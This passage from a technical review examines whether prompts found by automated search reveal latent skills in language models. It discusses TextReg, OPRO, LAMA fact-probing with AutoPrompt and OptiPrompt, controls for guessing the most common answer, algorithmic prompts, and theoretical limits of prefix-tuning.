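| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 55.2% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 56.9% |
| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 49.3% | 46.1% | 46.4% | 51.5% |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 56.5% | 59.4% | 62.3% | 68.4% |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 52.0% | 57.7% | 58.8% | 64.1% |
| SVAMP | 87.4% | 84.5% | 86.2% | 87.0% |
| MultiArith | 95.6% | 93.3% | 95.3% | 95.7% |

Across 24 combinations of model and test dataset, TextGrad's prompts did worse than the no-search baseline in 14 and REVOLVE's in 12. TextReg's prompts did worse in only two. The best results were on object-tracking problems. With TextReg's prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on seven-object problems rose from 48.5% to 76.6%, although the search had used only three-object problems. This is better evidence of a general procedure than a gain on new three-object problems would be.

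Fu and colleagues attribute the failures to prompts that grow longer while their rules become narrower. To describe this, they define a prompt's inefficiency as:

I(p) = (length of p in tokens) × (1 − average scope of its rules)

A rule's scope is a number from 0 to 1 for how relevant the rule is across the whole range of problems. For a counting task, "List each item one by one before counting" has a broad scope, while a rule about whether tomatoes are vegetables has a narrow one. A 300-token prompt has an inefficiency of 30 if the average scope is 0.9 and 180 if it is 0.4. The researchers do not calculate inefficiency during a search because they have no direct way to measure scope. Instead, TextReg has a language model discard feedback that applies only to particular examples. It also checks each rewrite for unnecessary length and narrower rules.

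Fu and colleagues argue that a prompt can keep working on unseen problems of the original kind but fail on harder ones. Their main comparison does not establish this, because it has no scores for new problems of the original three-object kind and changes both the model and the difficulty. A low score could mean the prompt was too specialized to easy problems, did not suit the new model or never worked well. Running each prompt on three-object and seven-object problems with both the original model and the new ones would separate these explanations.

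Some benchmarks use private problems that differ from the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of interactive games in which the public games mainly demonstrate the format. The private games are harder and deliberately different in kind, so developers cannot prepare for them by tailoring a system to the public ones. This guards against overfitting both by prompts alone and by scaffolds, which are the prompts, tools and programs that developers build around a model.

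*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compared several scaffolds for coding agents on the 25 public games, and some later runs came close to the maximum score. The researchers interpret these results as saturation of the public set only, since performance on the private games remains unknown. They withheld the games' names, but the games were already public when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the training data of both models may include them. The results can support claims about which scaffold works best on those 25 games, but not about skill at unfamiliar games.

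### Other datasets

If a prompt found on one dataset also helps on another, it is less likely to depend on the first dataset's format or scoring rules. Yang and colleagues found instructions using GSM8K, then tested them on MultiArith and on AQuA, a dataset of multiple-choice algebra questions. The table gives PaLM 2-L's accuracy.

| Start of the answer | GSM8K | MultiArith | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
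| No instruction | 34.0% | 69.3% | 37.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8% | 87.5% | 44.1% |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way …" | 58.8% | 72.8% | 48.4% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% | 85.7% | 44.9% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2% | 95.3% | 54.3% |

OPRO's instruction was the best on all three datasets. It beat "Let's think step by step" by 9.6 points on MultiArith and 9.4 on AQuA, both slightly more than its lead on GSM8K. These results also make it less likely that the instruction won on GSM8K mainly by luck, because its advantage should then have shrunk on datasets that weren't used to choose it.

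The results for text-bison are more puzzling. On GSM8K, the model scored 64.4% with the instruction that the researchers carried over to the other datasets, the same as with "Let's think step by step". But the instruction beat that phrase by 4.3 points on MultiArith and 5.9 on AQuA. If the search had uncovered a skill on GSM8K, the score on GSM8K should have improved too. The instruction may have suited the other datasets better, or the differences may be partly noise.

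Fu and colleagues' results suggest that such gains do not always occur. On average, their prompts from GSM8K did no better than the baseline on SVAMP and MultiArith, even with TextReg. The models already scored around 87% on SVAMP and 96% on MultiArith with the baseline, so there was little left to elicit. Fu and colleagues also tested the prompts on models not used in the search, whereas Yang and colleagues used the same model for both.

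### Other models

Moving a prompt to another model tests the prompt more than the original model's skill. If the prompt works on both models, it probably does not rely on a quirk of either, but it could still contain answers or a method that any capable model can use. If it fails on the new model, that model may lack the skill or need different wording. Neither result undermines the original model's success on unseen problems.

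The evidence suggests that discovered prompts often transfer poorly between models. Fu and colleagues used TextGrad to generate prompts with one model, then tested them on others. On seven-object tracking problems, the same prompts raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 18.2 points over the baseline but lowered Qwen2-7B's by 0.8. On five-object deduction problems, they barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy but lowered that of Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, by 10.5 points. Because a separate model generated the prompts, these results show how differently other models can respond to the same text.

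Zhang and colleagues provide another example, though they did not set out to test transfer between models. Their searches with Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-70b both ended with the phrase "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with school mathematics. Compared with "Let's think step by step", it raised the smaller model's accuracy by 5.6 points and lowered the larger model's by 11.4. A researcher who had tried it only on the larger model would have seen no reason to use it on the smaller one.

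Even ordinary instructions can rank differently on different models. On GSM8K, "Let's think step by step" scored 13 points higher than "Let's work this out in a step by step way …" with PaLM 2-L but 1.2 points lower with text-bison.

Running a separate search on each model avoids this problem. Giummarra and colleagues did so with DeepSeek and Qwen, and GEPA improved both models' MATH-500 scores. That is evidence that the search method works on more than one model, but it doesn't show whether either model's prompt would work on the other. To find out what a new model can do, an evaluator should therefore search again instead of relying on prompts from an older one.

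### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes in wording can matter even on a single model. Yang and colleagues give three instructions with similar meanings and their scores on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L:

- "Let's think step by step." (71.8%)
- "Let's solve the problem together." (60.5%)
- "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." (49.4%)

The last instruction combines the ideas of the other two but scores lower than either. Each score comes from 1,319 problems, so sampling error cannot explain differences of 11 to 22 points.

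This sensitivity to wording seems to count against the idea that a search has found a general skill. A person who can solve a problem when told to think step by step would not lose a third of that ability when told to work together step by step. If the effect depends on the exact words, the prompt may be triggering something narrower than its meaning suggests. *The Master Key Hypothesis* counts a capability as present only if performance survives small changes of wording, so this one would not qualify.

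The wording of the instruction and the wording of the problem arguably play different roles. Harding and Sharadin's account allows the instruction to be peculiar, as long as the model's answers depend on the problem. PaLM 2-L solved 1,058 different problems after the same phrase about taking a deep breath, and nothing in the phrase could reveal any of the answers. It would be more worrying if the model's answers changed when someone reworded the problems without changing the numbers or the question.

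Part of the sensitivity may also arise because PaLM 2-L had learned to continue text, not to follow instructions, and treated each instruction as the opening of its own answer. Text that begins "Let's work together" may more often continue as a conversation than as a calculation. Scores on GSM8K varied much less with text-bison, which had been trained to follow instructions. The instructions Yang and colleagues report for it scored between 59.1% and 68.5%, compared with 49.4% to 80.2% for PaLM 2-L. The two models differ in other respects, so this is only suggestive.

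Another reply is that several quite different instructions produced similar scores. Besides the phrase about a deep breath, "Break this down." scored 79.9% with PaLM 2-L, and a longer instruction that mentions arithmetic and logic scored 78.5%. If the score depended on one exact string, other searches would be unlikely to reach nearly the same level with unrelated wording. The similar scores are easier to explain if the instructions all led the model to use the same underlying ability. However, the searches selected each instruction for its high score, so these results do not show how the model would respond to a typical instruction.

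Sensitivity to wording makes it hard to say how large a latent skill is. OPRO's instruction scores 8.4 points higher than "Let's think step by step" but 30.8 points higher than the version that adds "work together", and neither baseline is the only correct one. To address this, experimenters can test several reasonable baselines and several paraphrases of the discovered prompt, all on the same held-out problems.

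## Transfer produced by regularities in the data

A discovered prompt can raise a model's score on unseen problems because the answers to those problems follow the same pattern as the answers to the search problems. This can happen even when the two sets have no problems in common. The best-studied case comes from research between 2019 and 2021 on how many facts BERT, an early language model, had learned in training.

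### LAMA and the search for better templates

BERT predicts a missing word from the words around it. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) used this ability to compare BERT's knowledge with that of a conventional database, on a benchmark called LAMA. Each fact in LAMA has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. The part of LAMA that later studies used has 41 relations from the public database Wikidata, with up to 1,000 facts each.

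For every relation, a person wrote one template as a shared prompt, such as "X was born in …", where X stands for the subject and the dots for the missing object. BERT gets a fact right if it assigns the highest probability to the object. The benchmark's creators regarded the score as a lower bound on BERT's knowledge, because other templates might draw out more facts.

Other researchers then searched for such templates:

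- **LPAQA** (2020) collected candidate templates by text mining and paraphrasing, and chose those that worked best on a set of training facts.
- **AutoPrompt** (2020) placed a few "trigger" tokens between the subject and the missing word. It used BERT's gradients to replace one token at a time with another that should make the correct objects more likely.
- **OptiPrompt** (2021) replaced the tokens with learned vectors, which made it a search for soft prompts. It adjusted the vectors to minimize the average loss on 800 training facts per relation.

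All three used training facts that do not appear in LAMA. This seemed a sufficient safeguard, because a frozen prompt cannot contain answers that were not available to the search, and knowing one person's birthplace does not seem to help in working out another's. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021), which introduced OptiPrompt, gives the example of Dante and John Donne.

The table gives the percentage of facts that BERT got right, averaged over relations. The last column covers a harder version of LAMA that leaves out questions whose answers are easy to guess from the subject's name. For instance, BERT tends to assume that people with Italian-sounding names were born in Rome.

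| Templates | All 41 relations | Capital cities (two relations) | Without helpful names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 31.1 | 68.0 | 21.8 |
| LPAQA | 34.1 | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 58.0 | 31.3 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 59.6 | 38.4 |

If transfer to held-out facts shows latent knowledge, BERT knew far more facts than the original templates elicited. Capital cities are an exception, because every search made BERT worse at them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that few prompts work well for these relations and that a search has trouble finding them. However, unlike in the other relations, hardly any two subjects share an answer, so the training facts provide no common answer to guess.

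### What the training facts give away

Zhong and colleagues fitted two simple predictors to the training facts, without using BERT, to see how well those facts alone could predict LAMA's answers. The first always gives the relation's most common object and scored 17.3%. Some relations are very lopsided, with French the answer to 60% of the questions about native languages and Antarctica the answer to 72% of those about continents.

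The second, a naive Bayes classifier, also uses the words in the subject's name. It picks the object o with the highest value of

P(o) × P(o | w₁) × P(o | w₂) × …

where P(o) is the object's share of the relation's training facts, w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens in the name, and P(o | w) is estimated from how often o goes with names containing w. This classifier scored 24.6%. On questions about membership, it scored 59.6%, apparently by learning that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. On questions about manufacturers, it scored 62.0%, because names like "Chevrolet Impala" contain the answer. On capital cities, it scored 0.3%.

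To check whether prompts can exploit these patterns, the researchers then replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers and searched for prompts again. The random network contains no facts, so it can only succeed through what the prompt picked up from the training facts. On a slightly reduced version of LAMA, OptiPrompt got 19.9% of the answers right with the random network, compared with 50.8% with the trained one.

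Nearly all of the random network's correct answers were the most common object for the relation. The main exception was languages spoken, where it got 25.3% right and the most common answer accounted for only 7.3 of those percentage points. It answered English for some people and French for others, either at random or based on their names.

Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would not give the share of facts that BERT knows, because BERT may know many of the facts that a prompt can also guess, and a trained network may be better than a random one at exploiting patterns in the training facts. AutoPrompt illustrates the second possibility. It scored 0% with the random network, but with the trained network its prompts produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time for six relations.

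### The prompt that always answers "bishop"

One of these six relations is "position held", for which AutoPrompt found this template:

"X explorers voting municipal → consecrated …"

BERT completes the prompt with "bishop" for every subject in LAMA. Since about 27% of the answers are "bishop", accuracy rises from 8.0% with the original template to 27.2%. The experimenters had frozen the prompt and kept the test facts separate from those used to find it, and with 892 test questions, a gain of 19 points is far too large to be luck. But because BERT gives the same answer for every subject, the gain is not evidence that it has stored facts about any particular person.

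Inspecting the prompt would not have prevented this. AutoPrompt had already removed prompts that contained proper nouns or correct answers, but the word "consecrated" was enough to suggest a bishop. Other cases are harder to spot. For musical genres, BERT answers "jazz" almost every time after "X freaking genre orchestra fiction acid …". This raises its accuracy from 0.8% to 55.3%, and "jazz" is the correct answer in almost exactly 55.3% of cases.

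A readable template can also favor one answer. The original template for "position held" is "X has the position of …", and LPAQA's version adds only the word "a" at the end. With that change, BERT answers "bishop" 50.9% of the time instead of 9.5%, and its accuracy rises from 8.0% to 16.1%.

### Predictable and unpredictable facts

To find out how much of the improvement came from such patterns, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into "easy" and "hard" facts. A fact was easy if at least one of three models could predict it from the training facts: the naive Bayes classifier, a BERT trained on those facts after all its weights were randomized, or a BERT trained on them after only its word vectors were randomized. All other facts were hard. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the gain over the original templates in brackets.

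| Templates | Easy (10,546 facts) | Hard (23,493 facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 47.0 (+5.5) | 25.6 (+1.3) |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 (+26.7) | 26.7 (+2.4) |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 (+34.1) | 33.0 (+8.7) |

The results for individual relations imply that easy facts account for about 9.6 of AutoPrompt's 11.1-point overall gain and about 12.4 of OptiPrompt's 17.5. On these numbers, AutoPrompt revealed very little extra knowledge. OptiPrompt's gain on the hard facts is larger, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that it is better than AutoPrompt at learning from the training facts and at eliciting facts from BERT.

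They also point out two limits of this division. A hard fact may still be predictable from the training facts in some way that their three models missed. The division also does not show how BERT arrived at any particular answer, because BERT may know an easy fact that it could also have guessed. Even with the original templates, which nobody had fitted to the training facts, BERT got 41.5% of the easy facts right.

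The "bishop" prompt shows that the first limit matters in practice. It gets 2.1% of the 471 hard questions about position held right, or about ten. Each time, the answer is "bishop", but none of the three models predicted it for that person. So a prompt can score on the hard facts even when its output doesn't depend on the subject.

Individual answers also show that fitting a prompt to the training facts can hide knowledge. With the LPAQA template, BERT correctly placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Europe. With the AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt templates, it placed the mountain in Antarctica, the most common answer in the training facts. However, only OptiPrompt led BERT to answer that the Canadian prime minister William Lyon Mackenzie King worked in Ottawa. The other templates produced "Canada", "London" and "Montreal".

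### A test with balanced answers

Making all the answers equally common also removes the advantage of a common answer. Suppose a model knows 20% of the answers on a test and a quarter of the answers are "bishop". If its guesses on the other questions are always wrong, it scores 20%. A prompt that makes it guess "bishop" whenever it doesn't know the answer raises its score to about 40%, because a quarter of the remaining 80% are then correct. On a test with 40 equally common answers, the same prompt would raise the score to only 22%.

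In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built such a test, called WIKI-UNI. It has the same 41 relations as LAMA, but within each relation every object is the answer to the same number of questions. They tested a larger version of BERT with the original templates.

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
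| Share of questions to which BERT gave one of its five favorite answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT's most frequent answers were almost as dominant on WIKI-UNI as on LAMA, although they were now seldom correct. This suggests that its answers depended heavily on the template. To check, Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, so that BERT had to complete "… was born in …" without a name. In more than half of the relations, the distribution of its answers had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution when the subjects were shown.

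The fall in accuracy from 30.4% to 16.5% may overstate the role of guessing. A balanced test contains more questions about obscure places and people, and BERT probably stores fewer facts about these. The stability of its most frequent answers is therefore better evidence of guessing than the fall in accuracy.

Cao and colleagues go further, arguing that "better" prompts are simply those that fit the dataset's answers better. They hid the subject in each prompt and measured how far BERT's answers differed from the correct answers in LAMA. The difference was largest for the original templates and smallest for AutoPrompt's, which were also the most accurate of the three kinds tested. Some of the higher-scoring templates express the wrong relation. For a person's place of work, "x was born in y" scored 40.3%, while "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%.

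However, a template can also fit the answers better for a less objectionable reason. The original citizenship template, "x is y citizen", scored 0%. Its grammar calls for an adjective, but the answer key lists countries. BERT completed one such sentence about a Norwegian with "Danish". A template that calls for a country fits the answers better without favoring any one of them, and it also helps on facts that no one could predict from the training data. AutoPrompt raised accuracy on the hard citizenship facts from 0% to 43.1%, which accounts for over two-fifths of its average gain on hard facts.

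In a further experiment, Cao and colleagues found that worked examples helped BERT produce the right type of answer, such as a city, but did not help it choose the correct answer within that type. They put ten examples before each question, none of which contained the correct answer, and accuracy rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. When they ranked the correct answer only against others of the same type, its rank improved for 33% of the questions, worsened for 31% and stayed the same for the rest.

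### Answer format in current models

Guessing the most common answer is less useful on many of the tasks that researchers now use in prompt searches. In a typical mathematics test, for example, almost every problem has a different answer. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) also found that factual recall depends more on word associations than other tasks do. It compared the probabilities that language models assign to correct answers with how often related phrases from the question and answer occur together in the training text. The link was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and insignificant for translation.

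Any task can have a regularity in its answer format, because the same program usually scores every answer. A prompt that puts answers in a format the program can read on the search problems will also do so on the test problems. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K in which a model worked out the correct answer, 91, but mentioned 10 later in its final sentence. The scoring program took the last number as the answer and marked the response wrong. The prompt search fixed this by adding an instruction to display the final answer prominently at the end of the response.

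The effect can be large when a task requires strict formatting. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that a prompt search on small language models raised the accuracy of their structured output from 0% to 34.27%. Enforcing the format can slightly reduce a model's accuracy on the underlying task, so the increase probably did not come from better problem solving.

To separate such gains from gains in skill, Giummarra and colleagues distinguish three things a prompt can affect: the content of an answer, whether the answer is in a format the scoring program accepts, and whether the system returns a response at all. They recommend reporting the overall score along with how often a system completes its responses and how often the usable ones are correct. If the scoring program had accepted DeepSeek's six correct but misformatted answers on MATH-500, the gain from GEPA's prompt would have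 been 3.2 points instead of 5.6.

A weak starting prompt leaves more of these problems to fix. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three search methods on five tasks with three small models. For each of the 15 pairings of task and model, they compared the best search method with the better of two simple alternatives, an instruction to work step by step and a set of worked examples. The search method was significantly better in only five. On a retrieval task, GEPA raised Ministral 3's score by 22.2 points over the starting prompt, to 59.6%, but the step-by-step instruction scored 62.0%. Based on case studies, the researchers attribute some of the successful searches to better compliance with instructions, particularly about format, rather than to better reasoning.

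Format and problem solving are not always separable. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) examined prompts that three search methods found for HotpotQA. Both the original prompt and the discovered ones told the model to output only a JSON object. The model wrote reasoning before the object in 2.7% of responses with the original prompt and in 25.7% to 62.2% with the discovered prompts, which also scored higher. Writing out the reasoning probably helped the model combine facts from several articles, in which case the change of format also improved its problem solving. The researchers did not test this separately.

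An experimenter can try to separate the two by having the model first answer in ordinary language and then convert its answer into the required format. *The Format Tax* (2026) uses this design to study whether strict formats make models less accurate. In a prompt search, an experimenter could use the old and new prompts for the first step and the same formatting instruction for the second. If the new prompt's advantage disappears, it was probably due to format.

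Some edits appear to help with solving problems. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) compared the edits that different search methods made. Edits that called for step-by-step work were associated with better results on logical and sequential reasoning, while those that made the prompt more complex were associated with worse results on mathematics and on questions that require several facts. The study is observational, so other differences between the prompts may explain part of these associations.

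### Surface cues in the problems

A prompt can also direct a model to a feature of the problem that happens to go with the right answer. One example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) notes that in common datasets for this task, sentence pairs with many words in common are usually labeled "entailment" (the second follows from the first), and pairs whose second sentence contains a negation are usually labeled "contradiction".

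If every pair in the search data with many shared words is an entailment, a prompt that tells the model to count shared words will get the same score as one that states the intended rule. A prompt search may then have no way to tell the two apart. The word-counting prompt would also score well on new pairs from the same dataset, but it would fail on "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", which contain the same words but describe different events. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) addresses the problem of separating an intended rule from such a cue when training on few examples, and prompt searches often use few examples too.

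Researchers can measure a model's reliance on a cue by controlling how strongly the cue correlates with the answer. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) does this for models that learn by changing their weights. In one task, the models read biographies and identify each person as an attorney or a paralegal. In the training data, 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals are men. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on balanced data, in which gender is unrelated to occupation. They had to edit some biographies to get the right proportions, and they edited the same number in each occupation, presumably so that signs of editing would not become a new cue.

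The same data would suit a prompt search. If the two occupations are equally common, a prompt that makes the model judge by gender alone would score 95% on new biographies with the original proportions and 50% on balanced ones. A prompt that makes it judge by the person's work should score about the same on both.

### Controls and what they isolate

No single control covers all of these regularities. The table lists what each can detect and what it can miss.

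| Control | What it isolates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on a model without the knowledge | Correct answers that come from the search data through the prompt | Patterns that only a trained model can exploit |
| Fit a simple predictor to the search data | How much of the test is predictable without the language model | Subtler patterns, and whether the prompt uses the ones it finds |
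| Run the frozen prompt with the problem hidden | Answers that the prompt favors whatever the problem | Cues in the problem itself |
| Balance the answers, or a suspected cue, in the test set | Gains from favoring a common answer or following that cue | Cues that nobody thought to balance |
| Split the results by predictability | Whether the gain extends to problems that simple predictors get wrong | Other patterns in those problems, and improvements in format |
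| Score or format answers in the same lenient way for both prompts | Gains from presenting the same answer differently | Favored answers and surface cues |

The random network is the strictest of these controls for BERT, but it is less useful for a model that follows written instructions. A network with random weights cannot follow "Work step by step", so its failure would be weak evidence about why the instruction works on a trained model. A better comparison is a trained model that can follow the prompt but lacks the skill being tested.

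The controls also help when comparing models. Zhong and colleagues found that OptiPrompt got 52.7% of the facts right with the larger version of BERT, compared with 50.8% with the smaller one. With random weights, the larger network scored slightly lower (19.3% compared with 19.9%), so without pretraining it was no better at picking up patterns from the training facts. This makes it more likely that the larger BERT stores one or two percent more of the facts.

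The easiest first checks on a new prompt search are to count how often the model gives each answer under the old and new prompts and to fit a simple predictor to the search data. The count alone would have exposed the "bishop" prompt. If the answers vary with the problem and the predictor does poorly, guessing the common answer cannot explain much of the gain. Reading a sample of the corrected answers will then show whether the improvement was mostly in format. Balanced tests take more work because someone has to identify the cue and find or write problems in which it points to the wrong answer.

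## Transfer produced by a method written in the prompt

A prompt can also succeed on unseen problems because it contains a correct procedure for solving them. Controls for favored answers and surface cues would not detect such a prompt, since the model's answers depend on each problem in the right way. Success on these problems therefore does not show how much of the skill was in the model and how much was in the prompt.

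Prompts range from those that supply none of a method to those that supply all of it. "Work step by step" contains nothing about addition, so a model that adds correctly after reading it must already have the method. A full written algorithm for long addition explains how to line up the digits, add each pair and carry. A model could follow it by copying digits and adding single-digit numbers, even if it did not already know how to combine those operations.

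### Long addition written out in full

Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, wrote prompts of the second kind, which they call algorithmic prompts. They used them with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The addition prompt explains every step of three sums whose answers have at most five digits. They then tested Codex on sums with answers of up to 19 digits.

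They compared this prompt with simpler ones. One gave examples with only their answers, and another gave examples with explanations that a model had produced after the phrase "let's think step by step". Accuracy with both fell as the numbers got longer. The table shows results for the algorithmic prompts and the best alternative at the greatest length tested for each task. Guessing scores 50% on parity (whether a count of ones is odd or even).

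| Task | Length tested | Best alternative | Algorithmic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 19 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Subtraction | 14 | 16.7% | 65.6% |
| Multiplication | 7 | 5.5% | 79.7% |
| Parity | 20 | 50.0% | 95.0% |

The addition result easily passes a transfer test. One fixed prompt beat the baseline by 81 points on sums almost four times as long as its examples. But people wrote the method into the prompt, and two findings indicate that Codex was following it. Whenever Codex got a sum right, all its intermediate steps were right. And when the researchers put a mistake into every calculation step of the examples, accuracy fell to nearly zero. If the examples had merely reminded Codex of a method it already knew, it would probably have kept adding correctly.

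The level of detail mattered too. Accuracy dropped considerably when the researchers left out the equation that shows how to work out each carry. Without it, a model could infer from 182 + 376 alone that the second column from the right always produces a carry, because in this example that column produces one and the first does not.

Without help, Codex could multiply a one-digit number by a number of up to three digits, but it did much worse on longer numbers. The multiplication prompt therefore leaves the small products to the model and spells out only how to combine them. The score of 79.7% reflects both a latent skill at small products and a supplied method for large ones.

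A supplied method can also interfere with other skills. Zhou and colleagues tested Codex on about 50 word problems that require adding large numbers. In one version of the test, Codex could pass each sum to a second copy of itself that had the addition prompt. The share of correct additions rose from 61.9% to 98.4%, but the share of problems that Codex set up correctly fell from 70.6% to 57.7%. Overall accuracy still rose from 27.4% to 55.8%. A prompt's effect on the total score can therefore hide a gain in one skill and a loss in another.

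### A program the model found itself

In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24, using each number once. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). A short program can solve any such puzzle by trying every combination. There are 24 ways to order the numbers, 64 ways to choose three operations and five ways to place the brackets, so it has at most 7,680 expressions to check.

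In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o found this method itself. The model keeps written notes as it works through a series of problems. It reads the notes when solving each one and updates them, saving what seems useful and removing what seems wrong. It doesn't receive the correct answers. Early in a series of 100 puzzles, GPT-4o wrote and saved a program that tries every combination, then reused much the same program on later puzzles.

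The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used a second task in which the model inserts the missing operations into an equation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Set-up | Game of 24, GPT-4o | Game of 24, Claude | Equations, GPT-4o | Equations, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 10.0 | 12.0 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| Fuller instructions, no notes | 19.0 | 10.0 | 88.0 | 56.4 |
| Similar past problems and the model's answers, no notes | 6.0 | 11.0 | 100 | 60.4 |
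| Notes and similar past problems | 99.0 | 14.0 | 99.2 | 97.8 |

People wrote the fuller instructions, which include guidance on writing and running Python code. These instructions account for only nine points of GPT-4o's gain on the Game of 24, so most of the gain came from reusing the saved program. The instructions account for much more on other tasks. On AIME problems from 2020–2024, Claude rose from 6.7% to 40.6% with notes and similar past problems, but reached 30.1% with the instructions alone.

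GPT-4o had not seen the later puzzles when it saved the program, but the set-up is not a standard transfer test because the notes can change after every problem. An experimenter could make it one by freezing the notes halfway through and testing on the remaining puzzles.

GPT-4o's result is evidence that it could write a suitable program and recognize that it was useful. The result is weaker evidence of skill at arithmetic, because the Python interpreter did the calculations. The task made it easy to find a good method without an answer key, since anyone can check whether an expression equals 24. On tasks where mistakes are harder to spot, a model may save a faulty method and repeat it. Suzgun and colleagues found that smaller models had smaller and less consistent gains, partly because they produced too few correct solutions to save.

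### Who supplied the method

Many discovered prompts fall between these two cases. In Mitra and Mahmud's searches, GPT-5 wrote rules for smaller models, so the rules may contain methods that the smaller models could not have found. Even when a model writes its own prompt, as in some uses of GEPA, it may work out the method from correct answers or expert feedback. The conclusion that a successful transfer test supports therefore depends on where the method came from.

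| Source of the method | What success on new problems supports |
|---|---|
| A person or a stronger model | The model can carry out the method |
| The same model, using correct answers or feedback | The model can work out the method from that information and carry it out |
| The same model, without answers | The model can find the method and carry it out, given similar tools and enough attempts |

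### What a prompt cannot add to a fixed model

If prompts could only activate what a model had learned in training, a method supplied in the prompt would be less of a worry. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) argue for a version of this view. They studied prefix-tuning, which inserts learned vectors into every layer of a model, whereas a soft prompt inserts them only into the input. A prefix can do anything that a text prompt or a soft prompt can do, so the limits of prefixes also apply to both kinds of prompt.

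Their main result concerns attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. If a prefix takes a share a of a token's attention, then for every token j in the text:

New attention to j = old attention to j × (1 − a)

Suppose a token gives 60% of its attention to one word, 30% to a second and 10% to a third. If a prefix takes half the attention, these shares become 30%, 15% and 5%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second, and no prefix can change that ratio in this layer. Besides shrinking the shares, a prefix of one vector can only push the layer's output in a fixed direction. Retraining the weights, unlike adding a prefix, can also change the ratios.

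To test what this means in practice, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of digits and then learned a prefix for another task. In the table, "four tasks" means sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. All four appeared equally often in training, with no indication of which one to perform.

| Trained on | Prefix learned for | Accuracy before | Accuracy with prefix |
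|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting upwards | Sorting downwards | 0% | 0% |
| Four tasks | Sorting downwards | 25% | 90% |
| Four tasks | Sorting upwards, then adding one | 0% | 93% |
| Four tasks | Counting how often each digit occurs | 0% | 1% |

In the first row, retraining all the weights raised accuracy on downward sorting to 85%, so a model of that size could learn the task. The researchers conclude that a prefix can select or combine skills learned in training, but cannot teach a completely new one.

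The equation is exact only for a layer whose input the prefix has not already altered. In a deeper network, a prefix can change the next layer's input, and therefore its attention. Petrov and colleagues argue that this indirect effect is also limited, but their case for deep networks is less conclusive than their proof for one layer. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed attention patterns in large language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. Prefix-tuning still performed badly, so the paper suggests that an inability to change attention may not be the reason. These results don't refute the equation, because a prefix can change the overall pattern just by taking attention from the text, but they make it less certain that the equation explains what large models can and cannot do.

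Other work finds similar limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a one-layer transformer with fixed weights cannot learn some simple datasets from a soft prompt. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained model as a predictor that starts with beliefs about which task it faces and updates them as it reads the prompt. Suppose a model has learned to predict coin tosses when every bias is equally likely. A prompt with many heads makes it predict like a coin biased towards heads. But no series of tosses can make it expect a coin strongly biased towards either heads or tails, with nothing in between, because more tosses only narrow its beliefs around a single bias. Giving the model that expectation would require changing its weights.

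### Transformers that can follow any program

Some theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single transformer with fixed weights can compute every computable function, given a suitable prompt for each one. Each prompt works for every input to its function, however long.

The prompt is a program in a very simple language. Each instruction moves along one of two tapes of zeros and ones, writes a zero or a one, jumps to another instruction depending on the current digit, or halts. The transformer carries out these instructions and writes down each step so that it can always work out where it is in the program. The prompt cannot list all the answers, because it is finite and there can be infinitely many inputs. The transformer also cannot have memorized every function, because there are infinitely many functions.

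With the right prompts, this transformer would pass a transfer test on any computable task, even though the only skill in its weights is carrying out simple instructions. The theorem is therefore the clearest counterexample to inferring latent skill from transfer.

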